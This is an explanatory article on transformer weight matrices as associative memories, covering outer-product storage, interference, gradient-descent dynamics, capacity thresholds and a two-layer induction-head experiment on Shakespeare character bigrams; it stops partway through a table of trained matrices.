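# Transformers as associative memories: how attention circuits form in training and what the singular values of data and gradients explain

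## What does it mean to call a weight matrix an associative memory?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Most of what it learns in training is stored in its weights, which are large matrices of numbers. A person can tell almost nothing about what the model has learned by looking at the numbers in such a matrix.

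An associative memory is a store that returns one item when given another, related item. For example, it might return "Paris" when given "France". A line of theoretical work treats each weight matrix in a transformer as a simple associative memory, a sum of small matrices, one for each stored pair. Transformers are normally trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Treating the matrices as memories lets researchers follow this training pair by pair and ask which associations it writes into which matrix, how strongly, and how much the associations interfere with one another.

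### The parts of a transformer

The notation below comes from *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), which uses a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no normalisation. Each token $z$ in a vocabulary of $N$ tokens has an embedding $w_E(z)$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The model adds a positional embedding $p_t$, which marks the token's place $t$ in the sequence. The residual stream at that position starts as the sum $x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t$. Each layer adds a vector to the stream, so at any depth $x_t$ is the sum of the original embeddings and all the earlier layers' outputs.

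Attention moves information between positions. For position $t$, the head scores every position $s$ up to $t$, converts the scores into weights $a_{ts}$ that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum:

$$x'_t = W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(x_s^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(x_r^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t)}.$$

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. The formula's four matrices act as two products. The key-query matrix $W_K^\top W_Q$ determines how much attention each token receives, and the output-value matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what an attended token contributes. Full-size models run several heads in parallel, each in a lower-dimensional space.

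A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It usually consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them, but the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues uses a single matrix. The unembedding comes last and holds an output vector $w_U(k)$ for each token $k$. The score of $k$ as the next token is $\xi_k = w_U(k)^\top x_t$, and a softmax over all $N$ scores gives the predicted probabilities $\hat p(k)$. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log \hat p(y)$, where $y$ is the actual next token. The loss is zero when the model gives $y$ probability 1, and $\log N$ when it gives every token the same probability.

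### Storing pairs as outer products

Attention scores and next-token scores share a form. A vector $u$ goes through a matrix $W$, and a dot product compares the result with a second vector $v$, which gives the number $v^\top W u$. Suppose there are input vectors $u_i$ and output vectors $v_j$, all of length one, and that within each set the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles, with dot product zero). The outer product $v_j u_i^\top$ is the $d \times d$ matrix that sends $u_i$ to $v_j$ and sends anything orthogonal to $u_i$ to zero. A weighted sum of such matrices,

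$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top,$$

can then hold many pairs at once, and $v_j^\top W u_i = \alpha_{ij}$ reads back the strength of any one of them. To recall what goes with $u_i$, one computes this score for every candidate $j$ and takes the highest. In a key-query matrix the two vectors are a query and a key. In a feed-forward matrix they may be the embedding of the current token and the unembedding of the token that should follow.

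The construction is more than fifty years old. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of a key $q$ and a datum $x$ as $M = c \sum_p x^{(p)} q^{(p)\top}$, with $c$ a constant, and recalled a datum by multiplying $M$ by its key. He was replacing the "Lernmatrix" of Karl Steinbuch and a related network by Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, both of which used switches where he used products of signals. Multiplying out the recall step gives

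$$M q^{(r)} = c\,\lVert q^{(r)}\rVert^2 x^{(r)} + c \sum_{p \neq r} \big(q^{(p)\top} q^{(r)}\big)\, x^{(p)}.$$

The first term is the stored item we want to retrieve. The second term, which Kohonen named crosstalk, contains every other stored item, weighted by how much its key overlaps with the key we are using. If the keys are orthogonal, the crosstalk is zero and recall is perfect.

Given $d$ linearly independent inputs and $d$ linearly independent outputs, every $d \times d$ matrix equals such a sum for some choice of the $\alpha_{ij}$, so this form alone does not distinguish a memory from any other matrix. The formal definition in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) also requires the vectors to be nearly orthogonal, which still does not rule out much. Calling a trained matrix an associative memory is informative only with the further claim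 that the vectors have a known meaning (they represent tokens, positions, or fixed transformations of these) and that the large coefficients are on the pairs the task requires. This claim can be false, and anyone with access to the weights can check it by computing the scores.

### Why random vectors will nearly do

A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors, and vocabularies are much larger than that. The language model examined in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) had $d = 1024$ and a vocabulary of roughly 270,000 tokens. Theorists therefore use almost orthogonal vectors instead, and the easiest way to get them is to draw them at random.

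Let each entry of each vector be an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The squared length of a vector is a sum of $d$ squares that average $1/d$ each, so it is close to 1. The dot product of two different vectors is a sum of $d$ independent products, each with mean zero and variance $1/d^2$, so its variance is $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$. Its typical size is the square root of that, $1/\sqrt d$. In two dimensions this is 0.71, so the vectors are usually far from orthogonal. At $d = 128$, the size Bietti and colleagues mostly use, it is 0.09, and at $d = 1024$ it is 0.03.

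A similar argument applies to a random matrix. If the entries of $W_0$ have variance $1/d$, then $W_0 u$ has about the same length as $u$ and is nearly orthogonal to it. An untrained layer therefore passes on a transformed copy of each embedding, which later layers can distinguish from the original. The induction head, the circuit that copies from context, depends on this. The near-orthogonality also means that a randomly initialised matrix gives every pair of token vectors a score near zero, so the memory starts with almost no stored associations.

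Trained embeddings are not random, because related words tend to acquire related vectors. Bietti and colleagues list structured embeddings among the things their model omits.

### Interference in a small example

With overlapping vectors the recall score picks up extra terms:

$$v_j^\top W u_i = \sum_{k,l} \alpha_{kl}\, (v_j^\top v_l)(u_k^\top u_i).$$

The term with $k = i$ and $l = j$ is the association in question. All the other terms are interference, which is the same as Kohonen's crosstalk.

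*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) illustrates such a memory with countries and their capitals. Three of those pairs are enough to show interference. In three dimensions, the USA, France and Japan can each have their own axis, and so can Washington, Paris and Tokyo. Every correct pair then scores exactly 1 and every wrong pair 0.

In two dimensions three directions cannot all be orthogonal. Put the USA at $(1, 0)$, France at $(0, 1)$ and Japan at $(0.6, 0.8)$. Put Washington at $(1, 0)$, Paris at $(0, 1)$ and Tokyo at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Storing the three pairs with strength 1 gives

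$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.48 & 0.64 \\ 0.36 & 1.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input "USA", Washington scores 1 from its own association and $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ from the Japanese one, for a total of 1.48. Tokyo scores $0.8$ because it resembles Washington and $0.6$ because Japan resembles the USA, for a total of 1.40. Washington's score is higher by 0.08, so the output is correct, as it is for the other two countries. We can now store the Japanese pair twice as strongly and leave the others unchanged.

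| Input | All strengths 1: Washington / Paris / Tokyo | Japan–Tokyo at 2: Washington / Paris / Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| USA | **1.48** / 0.36 / 1.40 | 1.96 / 0.72 / **2.00** |
| France | 0.64 / **1.48** / 1.40 | 1.28 / 1.96 / **2.20** |
| Japan | 1.40 / 1.40 / **1.96** | 2.20 / 2.00 / **2.96** |

Tokyo now has the highest score for all three countries. The American and French associations are still in the matrix at their old strength, but recall fails for both because the Tokyo association outweighs them. This happens far more easily in two dimensions than in a thousand. But real models store many more than three pairs, and the pairs differ in frequency by much more than a factor of two, so the number of associations a matrix can hold before recall fails matters even when $d$ is large.

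### How gradient descent writes the memory

Kohonen stored his pairs in the matrix by a fixed rule, but a transformer's weights are learned, so we need a reason to expect the same form after training. Bietti and colleagues give one in the first lemma of their paper. They consider a single matrix $W$ between fixed embeddings and fixed unembeddings, used to predict an output token $y$ from an input token $z$. The score of candidate $k$ is $\xi_k = w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$.

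The derivation takes three steps. The loss is $-\xi_y + \log \sum_j e^{\xi_j}$, and its derivative with respect to $\xi_k$ is $\hat p(k|z)$, minus 1 if $k$ happens to be the true output. Next, $\xi_k$ is linear in $W$, and its gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top$. The chain rule multiplies the two. Averaging over the data then turns "1 if $k$ is the true output" into the true conditional probability $p(k|z)$. With the sign flipped, because gradient descent moves downhill, the result is

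$$-\nabla L(W) = \sum_z p(z) \sum_k \big[\, p(k|z) - \hat p(k|z) \,\big]\; w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top .$$

So each step of gradient descent only adds outer products of token vectors to the matrix. The coefficient of the pair $(z, k)$ changes by the product of the step size, the frequency of $z$, and the true probability minus the predicted one. After any number of steps, the matrix is its random starting point plus a weighted sum of outer products. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, rescales the starting point but does not alter this form.) The loss is also convex in $W$, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the embeddings are linearly independent, and the unembeddings are too, the gradient is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones for every input that occurs.

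One step by hand shows what the weighting does. Suppose the data contain only two kinds of pair. "New" makes up three quarters of the inputs and "York" always follows it; "Hong" makes up the remaining quarter and "Kong" always follows. Let the embeddings of "New" and "Hong" be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, let the unembeddings of "York" and "Kong" be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and start from $W = 0$, where the model gives both outputs probability one half. The coefficient for New–York is $0.75 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.375$ and that for New–Kong is $0.75 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.375$. For Hong–Kong and Hong–York they are $0.125$ and $-0.125$. A step of size 4 gives

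$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with "New" and "Hong" as the columns and "York" and "Kong" as the rows. The model now predicts "York" after "New" with probability 0.95 and "Kong" after "Hong" with probability 0.73. The common pair is ahead, as one would expect. But the next step favours the rare one: its coefficient is $0.25 \times 0.27 = 0.067$, against $0.75 \times 0.047 = 0.036$ for New–York, which has little error left to correct.

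Kohonen's rule writes each pair in proportion to how often it occurs, even if the memory already has it. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that one gradient step produces the same plain sum of outer products on a simpler loss that only rewards a high score for the right answer. With cross-entropy, the softmax shrinks the update for a pair as the memory learns it.

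The lemma assumes that a single token's embedding enters the matrix, whereas in a transformer the input is a sum of several vectors. Because $W(u_1 + u_2) = Wu_1 + Wu_2$, a matrix that stores only associations between positions maps the token part of the input to little more than noise. For the same reason, the output for $u_1 + u_2$ is always the sum of the outputs for $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the model needs a non-linear layer to map the combination to anything else. Transformers also differ from the lemma's setting because their key-query and output-value matrices are products of two trained factors. Bietti and colleagues show that if each factor is a random matrix plus outer products of the kind one gradient step would add, the product encodes the same associations, provided that both $d$ and the width of the head are large.

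The assumption of fixed embeddings is harder to justify, because real training changes them too. Nichani and colleagues defend it by noting that the whole network uses the embeddings, so training can't rearrange them just to suit one matrix and its subtask. This is plausible for a large model trained on varied text, but less so for a small one trained on a single task.

### Singular values

There is a second way to break a matrix into outer products, and it needs no token vectors at all. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as

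$$M = \sum_r \sigma_r\, a_r b_r^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the $a_r$ are orthogonal to one another and have length one, and so do the $b_r$. Each term is a rank-one pattern, meaning that its output always points along the single direction $a_r$, and the singular value $\sigma_r$ gives its strength. Take a memory with two inputs and two outputs in which each input scores 2 for its own output and 1 for the other:

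$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \cdot \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 3 and 1. The stronger pattern holds what the two inputs have in common, since both inputs raise both outputs. The weaker pattern holds the difference between them. Deleting the weaker pattern makes every entry 1.5, which removes all the information about which output belongs to which input.

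Singular patterns are therefore not the same as stored associations, and a matrix can have different numbers of each. The matrix $W_1$ from the hand calculation gets both of its associations right with a single non-zero singular value, $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$. One is enough because both inputs move the two outputs along the same line, in opposite directions, with one output rising as the other falls. A gradient is also a matrix, so it has its own SVD. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* defines a family of training methods by what they do to the gradient's singular values before adding the gradient to the weights.

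### Two other things called associative memory

Writing on transformers also uses "associative memory" in other senses. The best known goes back to Hopfield (1982), *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, which describes a network that stores patterns of on-off neurons. Its connection matrix is also a sum of outer products, but of each pattern with itself, and with the diagonal set to zero. Recall works differently, because the neurons repeatedly switch on or off according to the input they receive from the others until the network settles into a stable state, ideally the stored pattern nearest to where it began. Hopfield objected that linear memories like Kohonen's respond to a mixed stimulus, 60% of one input and 40% of another, with a meaningless blend of the two outputs, whereas his network would usually choose the first. A transformer's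 weight matrix also blends outputs in this way, but it can still work because a softmax follows, and the right candidate only has to score higher than the rest.

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) extended Hopfield's idea to continuous vectors and showed that the network's update, $\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$, is the attention formula. Here $\xi$ is the query, the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the softmax favors the patterns that best match the query. In a language model, the stored patterns are the keys of the tokens in the current context, so the memory's contents change with every prompt, and the weights only produce the keys and queries. In the outer-product reading, the weights themselves are the memory, and its contents stay the same across prompts. Both accounts can apply to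 the same attention head, since its key-query matrix stores learned matches between queries and keys, while the softmax retrieves from the context.

Geva and colleagues also looked for stored content in the weights, but in pairs of rows from the feed-forward layer, which they write as $f(xK^\top)V$, where $f$ is the non-linear function. Each row of $K$ is a key that detects some pattern in the input, and the matching row of $V$ is a value that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the key's activation. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys and had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments ending in "substitutes" or fragments about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked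 token matched the actual next word of its key's best fragment up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A single key-value pair also seldom determines a layer's prediction. For at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any of its individual values.

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) writes all three readings as one formula, $f(x) = \sum_i v_i\, \sigma(k_i^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the identity for a linear memory, an activation function for a feed-forward layer, and a softmax for attention. A sharper $\sigma$ reduces interference from keys that overlap with the right one. Wang and Sato build a feed-forward layer in which the first two readings nearly coincide. Its keys are the token embeddings, and the value for each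 token is a sum of unembeddings weighted by the log-probability of each next token. Without the non-linearity, the product of the layer's two matrices is a sum of outer products $w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$ whose coefficients are those log-probabilities.

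## How many associations can one matrix hold?

If token vectors had to be orthogonal, a $d \times d$ matrix could hold at most $d$ associations, one for every $d$ entries. Random vectors interfere with each other, but there can be far more than $d$ of them, and the capacity rises to about $d^2$ divided by a logarithmic factor.

These counts depend on what "holding" a pair means. In most of the work below, a matrix holds a pair if the right output scores higher than every other output in a fixed list. A Hopfield network must instead reproduce the stored pattern, and with $d$ neurons it can store only about $0.14d$ patterns.

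### Signal and noise in a plain sum

Nichani and colleagues give each of $N$ inputs a random unit vector $u_x$ and each of $M$ outputs a random unit vector $v_y$. They store the map $f$ from inputs to outputs as a plain sum, $W = \sum_z v_{f(z)} u_z^\top$, with every strength equal to 1. For an input $x$ and a wrong output $y$, the right output's lead is

$$(v_{f(x)} - v_y)^\top W u_x = \sum_z \big[(v_{f(x)} - v_y)^\top v_{f(z)}\big]\,\big[u_z^\top u_x\big].$$

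The term with $z = x$ is the signal and is close to 1. Almost every other term is a product of two small random overlaps, one between inputs and one between outputs. The input overlap has variance $1/d$, and the output overlap has variance $2/d$ because it involves two output vectors, so their product has variance $2/d^2$. Summing over $N$ inputs and adding about $2/d$ for the few terms that involve $v_y$ directly gives a total variance of about $2N/d^2 + 2/d$. The noise is therefore small compared with the signal as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$.

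Perfect recall needs a positive lead in all $N(M-1)$ comparisons, so the memory needs enough margin to keep the lead positive even where the noise is worst. Nichani and colleagues prove that the plain sum recalls everything with high probability once $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times a power of $\log N$. For example, suppose $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = M = 10{,}000$, which is ten times the orthogonal limit. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a lead of 1 is 6.7 standard deviations above zero. If the noise were exactly Gaussian, the chance of any failure among the hundred million comparisons would be below 0.1%.

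The theorem requires $f$ to be injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output. If $K$ inputs all map to the wrong output $y$, each has an output overlap close to $-1$ rather than small, so only the input overlap shrinks its term, and the variance grows to about $K/d$. With $M$ equally common outputs, $K$ is $N/M$, so the plain sum fails once $N$ is much larger than $Md$. A better choice of $W$ cannot help much, because the scores depend on $W$ only through its products with the $M$ output vectors, which contain $Md$ numbers in total. With few outputs, capacity drops back to the order of $d$.

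### Low rank and two layers

The matrices in an attention head are products of two thinner matrices, so their rank is at most the head's width $m$. Nichani and colleagues handle this case by multiplying the plain sum by $\sum_{i=1}^m g_i g_i^\top$, where the $g_i$ are random Gaussian vectors. The result has rank $m$ and recalls all $N$ pairs when $md$ exceeds $N$ times a power of $\log N$, so capacity still scales with the number of parameters.

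They prove the same $md$ scaling for a two-layer memory $V^\top \sigma(W u_x)$ with $m$ hidden units, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Roughly, the construction makes the output for $x$ close to

$$\sum_z v_{f(z)}\,(u_z^\top u_x)^k .$$

Raising the overlaps to a power $k$ leaves the matching key's overlap at 1 and shrinks the others. At $k = 3$, for example, an overlap of 0.03 becomes about 0.00003. Interference between keys nearly disappears. The remaining noise comes from approximating the power with only $m$ hidden units and has variance of order $N/(md)$. A model can therefore store more associations by widening its feed-forward layers without widening the residual stream, whereas $d$ limits how many a single matrix can hold.

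Nichani and colleagues also trained such memories on the map $f(x) = x$ with random, fixed embeddings, and searched for the largest $N$ at which accuracy reached 99%. As $N$ increased, $d^2$ for linear memories and $md$ for two-layer memories had to grow in proportion to $N \log N$. When they fixed the number of outputs at 32, the two-layer memories stored a number of pairs proportional to $md$, without the logarithmic factor.

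A bit-counting argument shows that no design can do much better than the plain sum. If each of $N$ inputs has an output drawn at random from $M$, writing down the whole map takes $N \log_2 M$ bits, and a model with zero loss must contain at least that many. The plain sum comes close to this bound because its entries can be rounded to about $\log d$ bits each without harming recall. The count leaves out the embeddings, which Nichani and colleagues treat as shared by the whole network. Other constructions memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt N$ parameters, but each parameter needs about $\sqrt N$ bits, so the total number of bits is no smaller.

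### The exact threshold

Two groups working in parallel in 2026 replaced "up to logarithms" with an exact constant. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the limit

$$\frac{N \log N}{d^2} = \frac12$$

for $N$ inputs with $N$ distinct outputs, random Gaussian vectors and natural logarithms. They obtained it for a simplified version of the problem and conjectured that the original has the same limit. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, then proved it for the original. As $N$ and $d$ grow, some matrix recalls every pair if the ratio stays below one half, and no matrix does if it stays above.

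The logarithm appears because the correct score must exceed the largest wrong score. If the matrix is scaled so that correct scores are about 1, wrong scores behave like Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s = \sqrt N / d$, and the largest of $N$ such scores is about $s\sqrt{2 \log N}$. Setting this maximum equal to 1 gives the threshold.

The plain sum reaches only a quarter of this capacity, with a limit at $N\log N/d^2 = 1/8$, because its correct scores also fluctuate with standard deviation $s$. Across $N$ inputs, the lowest correct score is about $1 - s\sqrt{2\log N}$, while the best competitor for that input scores about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$. For the correct score to stay higher, the noise must be half as large, so its variance must be a quarter as large.

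Barnfield and colleagues close the gap by correcting the plain sum. They reserve a vanishing fraction of the dimensions, store every pair in the rest, and find the few inputs whose lead is too small or negative. They then store those pairs again in the reserved dimensions, each with enough strength to make up its shortfall.

To show that no $W$ can pass the threshold, they rewrite each comparison as a condition that the entries of $W$, multiplied one by one with those of the matrix $(v_{f(x)} - v_y)u_x^\top$ and summed, give a positive number. Above the threshold, they find positive weights with which these matrices add up to zero. For a successful $W$, the sum of the positive numbers with the same weights would have to be both positive and zero, so no such $W$ exists.

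Giorlandino and colleagues instead studied a decoupled problem, in which every input has its own independent list of $N$ candidates. The original problem is harder to analyse because all inputs share the same list of outputs, so success on one input is correlated with success on another. In the decoupled problem, for any fixed $W$, the right candidate scores highest with probability $1/N$, independently for each input, so all $N$ inputs succeed with probability $N^{-N} = e^{-N \log N}$. The matrix has $d^2$ adjustable numbers, so the limit should lie where $N \log N$ is comparable to $d^2$. To get the factor of one half, they calculated how the volume of successful matrices shrinks as $N$ grows, using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

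When memories were trained on the original and decoupled problems, accuracy fell at the same load, and the learned matrices' singular values and the scores had the same distributions in both. The two storage limits have now been proved equal for matrices of unrestricted rank. At rank $m$, the limit has been proved for the decoupled problem, and the original has been shown to store at least as much, but nobody has proved that it can't store more.

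An optimal matrix improves on a plain sum by evening out the correct scores, without suppressing the wrong ones. If we scale each matrix so that the wrong scores have variance 1, the correct scores in a plain sum have a high average but also a variance of 1. For some inputs the correct score wins by far more than it needs to, while for others it loses. In the optimal matrix, the correct scores cluster just above $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, the level of the highest wrong score, and the wrong scores look the same as in the plain sum.

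Limiting the rank lowers the threshold less than proportionally. The threshold falls from 0.50 at full rank to 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at a quarter. According to the formula of Giorlandino and colleagues, the fraction of full capacity that a rank-$m$ memory keeps equals the fraction of the sum of a random matrix's squared singular values that comes from the $m$ largest. The small singular values contribute little to that sum, which is why halving the rank lowers the threshold so little.

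### A memory with 1,000 dimensions

At $d = 1{,}000$ the matrix has a million entries. Solving $N \log N = d^2/2 = 500{,}000$ gives about 46,500 pairs, or 0.72 bits of stored associations per entry. These formulas hold in the limit of large $d$, but trained memories of moderate size store noticeably more. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a corrected threshold, $d^2 = N(2\log N - 3 \log\log N)$. In their simulations, the fitted coefficient of $\log\log N$ was $-2.97$, against the predicted $-3$.

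They also study a weaker goal, ranking the right output near the top. This may be enough in a middle layer, since later layers refine its output. For this goal, the logarithm disappears and $N$ can grow in proportion to $d^2$.

| What the memory must do at $d = 1{,}000$ | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Recall every pair, orthogonal vectors | 1,000 |
| Recall every pair, random vectors, plain sum | 13,200 |
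| Recall every pair, random vectors, best matrix | 46,500 |
| The same, with the conjectured correction | 67,000 |
| Put nearly every right output in the top 1% | 123,000 |

### When some pairs are much more common than others

So far every pair has counted equally. Word frequencies are very uneven, and a memory too small for the whole vocabulary may still be right most of the time. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, let the token of rank $x$ occur with probability $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha > 1$, and give the memory $T$ random samples. The error is the probability of a wrong answer on a newly drawn token. Up to constants and logarithms it has two parts:

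$$\text{error} \approx T^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)} + d^{-c}.$$

The data term measures the error from tokens that are missing from the training samples. A token with probability below $1/T$ will probably not appear in $T$ samples, so most tokens ranked beyond $T^{1/\alpha}$ are missing. Tokens beyond that rank have a total probability of about $T^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$.

The exponent $c$ in the width term depends on the storage weights $q(x)$ in $W = \sum_x q(x)\, v_{f(x)} u_x^\top$. Cabannes and colleagues keep the number of outputs small, so many inputs share each output and interference is strong. Roughly, the memory recalls $x$ if $d\,q(x)^2$ exceeds the sum of all squared weights.

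If the weights equal the frequencies, $q = p$, the few most common tokens dominate the sum of squares, which stays nearly constant as the vocabulary grows. Recall then requires $p(x)^2$ to be above about $1/d$, so it works only up to rank $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$, which gives $c = (\alpha - 1)/(2\alpha)$. If all $N$ tokens have equal weight, the sum of squares is $N$, and the memory is too full to recall much when $d$ is far below $N$. The best possible exponent is $c = \alpha - 1$, which comes from storing roughly the $d$ most common tokens with equal weight and leaving out the rest.

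With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 1{,}000$, frequency weighting recalls about $1{,}000^{1/4} \approx 6$ tokens with an error of order 0.18, while the cutoff scheme recalls about a thousand with an error of order 0.001. Halving the error takes sixteen times the width under frequency weighting and twice the width under the cutoff. More data also remains useful for longer under the cutoff, because the data term $T^{-1/2}$ falls to 0.18 after about 30 samples but needs a million to reach 0.001. Cabannes and colleagues simulated 100 tokens with five outputs and unlimited data, and the errors fell as predicted, as $d^{-1/4}$ for frequency weighting and $d^{-1}$ for the cutoff.

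When the matrix is initialised at zero, the first gradient step weights each pair by its frequency, which is the inefficient scheme. The optimiser determines how far later steps correct this. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* studies this dependence.

The law changes with its assumptions. If every input has its own output, about $d^2$ of the most common pairs fit instead of $d$, and the exponent on $d$ doubles. If training can move the embeddings, the limit disappears, because all inputs with the same output can share that output's vector. Cabannes and colleagues got zero error on their 100 tokens with $d = 2$ this way. They doubt that a real transformer, whose heads share the embeddings, could do this to the same extent. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) adds a third term to the law for training data that lack tokens beyond some frequency rank, as text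 generated by another model may. Once the error from these missing tokens dominates, adding width or samples stops helping.

### Attention layers without feed-forward layers

In all these results, the memory's input is a single vector. For whole sequences, *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2024) proves that one attention layer with $H$ heads of width $d_h$ can memorise the right next token for at least $Hd_h + d$ sequences, whatever their length. An earlier bound by Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis was slightly lower, at $H(d_h - 1) + 1$, and required sequences no longer than $d$ tokens.

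The proof treats the output matrix as the unknown in a system of linear equations. Before that matrix acts, the heads produce $Hd_h$ numbers for each sequence, and the direct path around the attention layer supplies another $d$. If these lists of numbers are linearly independent across sequences, some output matrix maps each list to the vector the task requires. Most of the proof shows that suitable key-query matrices and embeddings exist.

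This guarantee is weak compared with the others. The heads have $4dHd_h$ parameters, so it uses about $4d$ parameters per association when there are many heads. One reason is that the proof makes the layer produce an exact target vector, although the right token only has to score highest. Trained layers did better than the bound in experiments by Dana and colleagues, who used a vocabulary of 50 tokens and all 2,500 two-token sequences. With $d = 10$ and 20 heads of width 10, the bound covers only 210 of these sequences. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, as the bound predicts, but with the square of the head width. In both cases it rose faster than the bound.

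The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Gradient descent can learn both the linear and the two-layer constructions of Nichani and colleagues, and can learn the linear one in a single step. Dana and colleagues also choose the embeddings to suit the proof, whereas the other theorems draw them at random. All these results assume that each input has one correct output, and count a success when that output ranks first. But text often allows several continuations. For example, "Arnold Schwarzenegger was a" could be followed by "actor" or "bodybuilder". Dana and colleagues show that matching the probabilities of the possible continuations is harder than ranking one answer first. In general, a transformer of width $d$ cannot exactly reproduce more than about $d$ different next-token distributions, however many layers it has.

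## What happens inside a small transformer as it learns to copy from context?

The capacity results cover a single matrix with a given list of pairs to store. In a transformer, several matrices learn at once, and what each can learn depends on what the others already do. Bietti and colleagues studied this on a task simple enough to work out in advance which pairs each matrix should store. They could then count, at any point in training, how many of those pairs each matrix had learned.

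The task involves two kinds of knowledge. In English, "h" often follows "t" regardless of the text, so a model can store that fact in its weights. The surname that follows "Anna" varies from novel to novel, so the model has to get it from the context.

### Shakespeare's letter pairs, with triggers

Each token is one of the 65 characters that occur in a small file of Shakespeare's text. Bietti and colleagues estimated the file's bigram statistics, which are the probabilities $\pi_b(j|i)$ that character $j$ directly follows character $i$. They then generated artificial sequences by drawing each character according to the one before it, so the sequences have Shakespeare's character pairs but hardly any of his words.

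A few characters, the triggers $q_1, \dots, q_K$, break this rule. For each new sequence, the generator draws an output token $o_k$ for every trigger, and throughout that sequence $o_k$ follows every occurrence of $q_k$:

$$p(j|i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j|i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,} \\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k, \\ 0 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j \neq o_k. \end{cases}$$

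Suppose "t" is a trigger, followed by "q" every time in one sequence and by "m" every time in the next. At the first "t" in a sequence, no model can reliably predict the next character. If the generator draws outputs uniformly, the best prediction gives each character probability 1/65, for a loss of $\log 65 \approx 4.17$. From the second "t" onwards, the answer is in the context, so a perfect model makes no errors. Bietti and colleagues therefore measure in-context accuracy only from the second occurrence of each trigger.

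The task has two versions. With fixed triggers, the same characters are triggers in every sequence. With random triggers, the generator also redraws the triggers for each sequence, usually in proportion to how common each character is, so a model has to work out from the context which characters are triggers.

Two-layer transformers reached an in-context accuracy of over 99% with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones, while one-layer transformers reached only about 55%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why depth matters. In a sequence of the form "A B … A", the model has to attend from the second A to B, but attention can only match vectors by their content, and the vectors at those two positions initially have nothing in common. An earlier layer first has to add information about A to the vector at B's position. One layer can still do better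 than chance, probably because an output token follows every occurrence of its trigger and so is unusually common in its sequence.

### Four trained matrices

An ordinary two-layer transformer has too many interacting parts to track this way, so Bietti and colleagues used their simplified model, which has two attention layers followed by the feed-forward matrix $W_F$. They trained only four of its matrices. The superscripts below give the layer.

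| Part | In training | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings $w_E$, unembeddings $w_U$, positions $p_t$ | fixed at random values | represent characters and positions |
| $W_Q^1, W_Q^2$ | fixed to the identity | none, so $W_K$ alone sets the attention scores |
| $W_V^1, W_O^1, W_V^2$ | fixed at random values | turn an attended vector into a new, recognisable one |
| $W_K^1$ | trained | sets where the first layer attends |
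| $W_K^2$ | trained | sets where the second layer attends |
| $W_O^2$ | trained | turns the attended character into a prediction |
| $W_F$ | trained | predicts from the current character |

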